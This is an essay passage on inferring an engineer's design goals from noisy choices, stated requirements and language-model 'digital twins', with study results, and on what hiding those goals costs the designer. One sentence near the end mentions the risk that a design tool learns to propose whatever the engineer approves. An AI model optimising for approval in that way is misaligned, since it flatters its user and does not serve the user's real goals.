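Noise in a designer's choices hides only the goals that an observer has to infer from those choices. Engineers usually write requirements before they start designing, and an observer can learn more from one line of a brief than from a long session of choices. Suppose there are 100 possible values for a saved kilogram, and the designer picks the less preferred option 25% of the time. An observer then needs at least 36 choices to find the right value, but could read it directly in a sentence such as "we will pay up to €12 per kilogram saved". Stated requirements can be wrong, as they were for the chemist who relied on molecular size without mentioning it. Records of how long each choice took also help the observer,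 mostly by showing how strong the clear preferences are.

An observer can use data from other designers to estimate a designer's goals before a session begins. If nine out of ten engineers in a firm put weight before cost, the observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a given engineer does too, which is equivalent to one answer at a 10% flip rate. But the observer can count the pooled data only once, and for the tenth engineer they favor the wrong priority, so that engineer's own answers have to overcome them.

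Language models could combine all of these sources. Several groups have built digital twins, models that use information about a person to answer questions as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys and economic games. In a 2026 revision of the study, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

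| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on a person's interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between guessing the most common answer and using the person's own answers when asked again. Training on other people's answers to the same questions raised that share to nearly four fifths.

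An observer can match people's answers more often than people repeat them, because both the original answer and the repeat contain errors. If people choose between two options and pick the one they don't prefer 11% of the time, they repeat themselves only 80% of the time, but an observer who had identified their real preferences would match 89% of their answers. A prediction that matched only 80% would still miss part of what they want.

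The method worked much less well for choices with consequences. In economic games with real money, the average error was 0.27 for predictions based on demographic details and 0.29 for those based on interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. These games resemble an engineer's trade-offs more than questions about politics and religion do.

Scores for digital twins can also look better than they are. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people, and reported that twins built from this dataset were 87% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconstructed that test and added a simpler method, which predicts the average answer to each question for everyone. People's own repeated answers scored 81.6 out of 100, the average answer 75.6 and the twins 72.7.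 The average also beat the language model in the paper's other three datasets.

Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how people differ from the average. About 61% of this variation was stable when people answered again roughly four weeks later, and most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. One person might like jazz more than others do and coriander less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The model did much better on questions about policy than on the rest, which may help explain why Park and colleagues got better results with a social survey.

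Other tests had similar results. In a follow-up with the same people, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the twins' average score on one scale nearly matched the humans' (3.573 against 3.579), but that the twins differed from each other less than people do. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality from people's writing and found that many models' predictions stayed close to typical scores.

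The most favourable result comes from data collected for other purposes. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%. Accuracy could be high even if every twin gave average answers, but the twins also had to tell people apart to reach the best correlation with people's answers on individual questions, which was 0.59. Firms hold comparable records about their customers, and an engineering firm's old project files might serve the same purpose.

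None of these studies involved engineers choosing designs, and the language models predicting the Novartis chemists' picks were right at most about 60% of the time. For now, a designer's own earlier choices are probably more revealing than a language model's guess. In Ahn and colleagues' data, a simple regression explained 15% of the variation between people, compared with 5% for the language model. The regression used people's records and was fitted to other people's answers to the same question. An observer with logs from many similar engineers could fit a similar regression.

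### What hiding costs the designer

Noise that hides an engineer's goal from a competitor can also prevent a design tool from optimizing for that goal. Suppose a tool asks an engineer eleven questions about whether low weight or low cost matters more, then recommends a light bracket or a cheap one based on the majority of the answers. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being the opposite of the engineer's true preference, the recommendation will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. If the engineer deliberately randomizes some answers to raise that chance to 40%, the recommendation will be wrong 25% of the time. A competitor who reads the log and infers the preference from the majority will also be wrong 25% of the time, because the competitor has the same evidence as the tool.

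Consistent deception has a similar drawback. An engineer who answers every question as if a kilogram were worth €18 can hide the true value of €12 however many questions the tool asks, as the data-sheet bias does. But the tool will then recommend brackets that suit someone who values a kilogram at €18.

Kumar and Garrabrant advise modeling people either very well or not at all, and noise that only partly hides a designer's goals achieves neither. A tool that learns from a few very noisy choices still has a human model, with whatever risks that brings, but the model is too poor for the tool to make good recommendations.

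An engineer can avoid some of this trade-off by controlling who sees the answers. If the tool runs on the engineer's own computer and sends no data to anyone else, it can learn the goal without a supplier or competitor learning it. This doesn't reduce the risk that the tool learns to propose whatever the engineer approves.

The engineer can also have the tool find the Pareto front, which requires no preference information beyond the list of objectives, and then choose a design from it unaided. The tool then gets almost no information about the engineer's preferences, but the engineer must search the front alone, which is hard with seven objectives and thousands of designs.

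Even then, the finished design can reveal the goal. If brackets get steadily more expensive to lighten, an engineer who values saving a kilogram at €12 will stop where removing another 100 grams would cost €1.20. A competitor who buys the product, weighs the bracket and knows what lighter ones cost can work out that value without seeing any of the noisy choices that led to the design. The estimate is only as good as the engineer's final choice, and it is much less exact when the best design jumps between a few corners of the design space as priorities change. In the study of the tracked vehicle with Ackermann steering, 1,000 different sets of weights led to only five designs, so the finished vehicle would only narrow down its designer's priorities.
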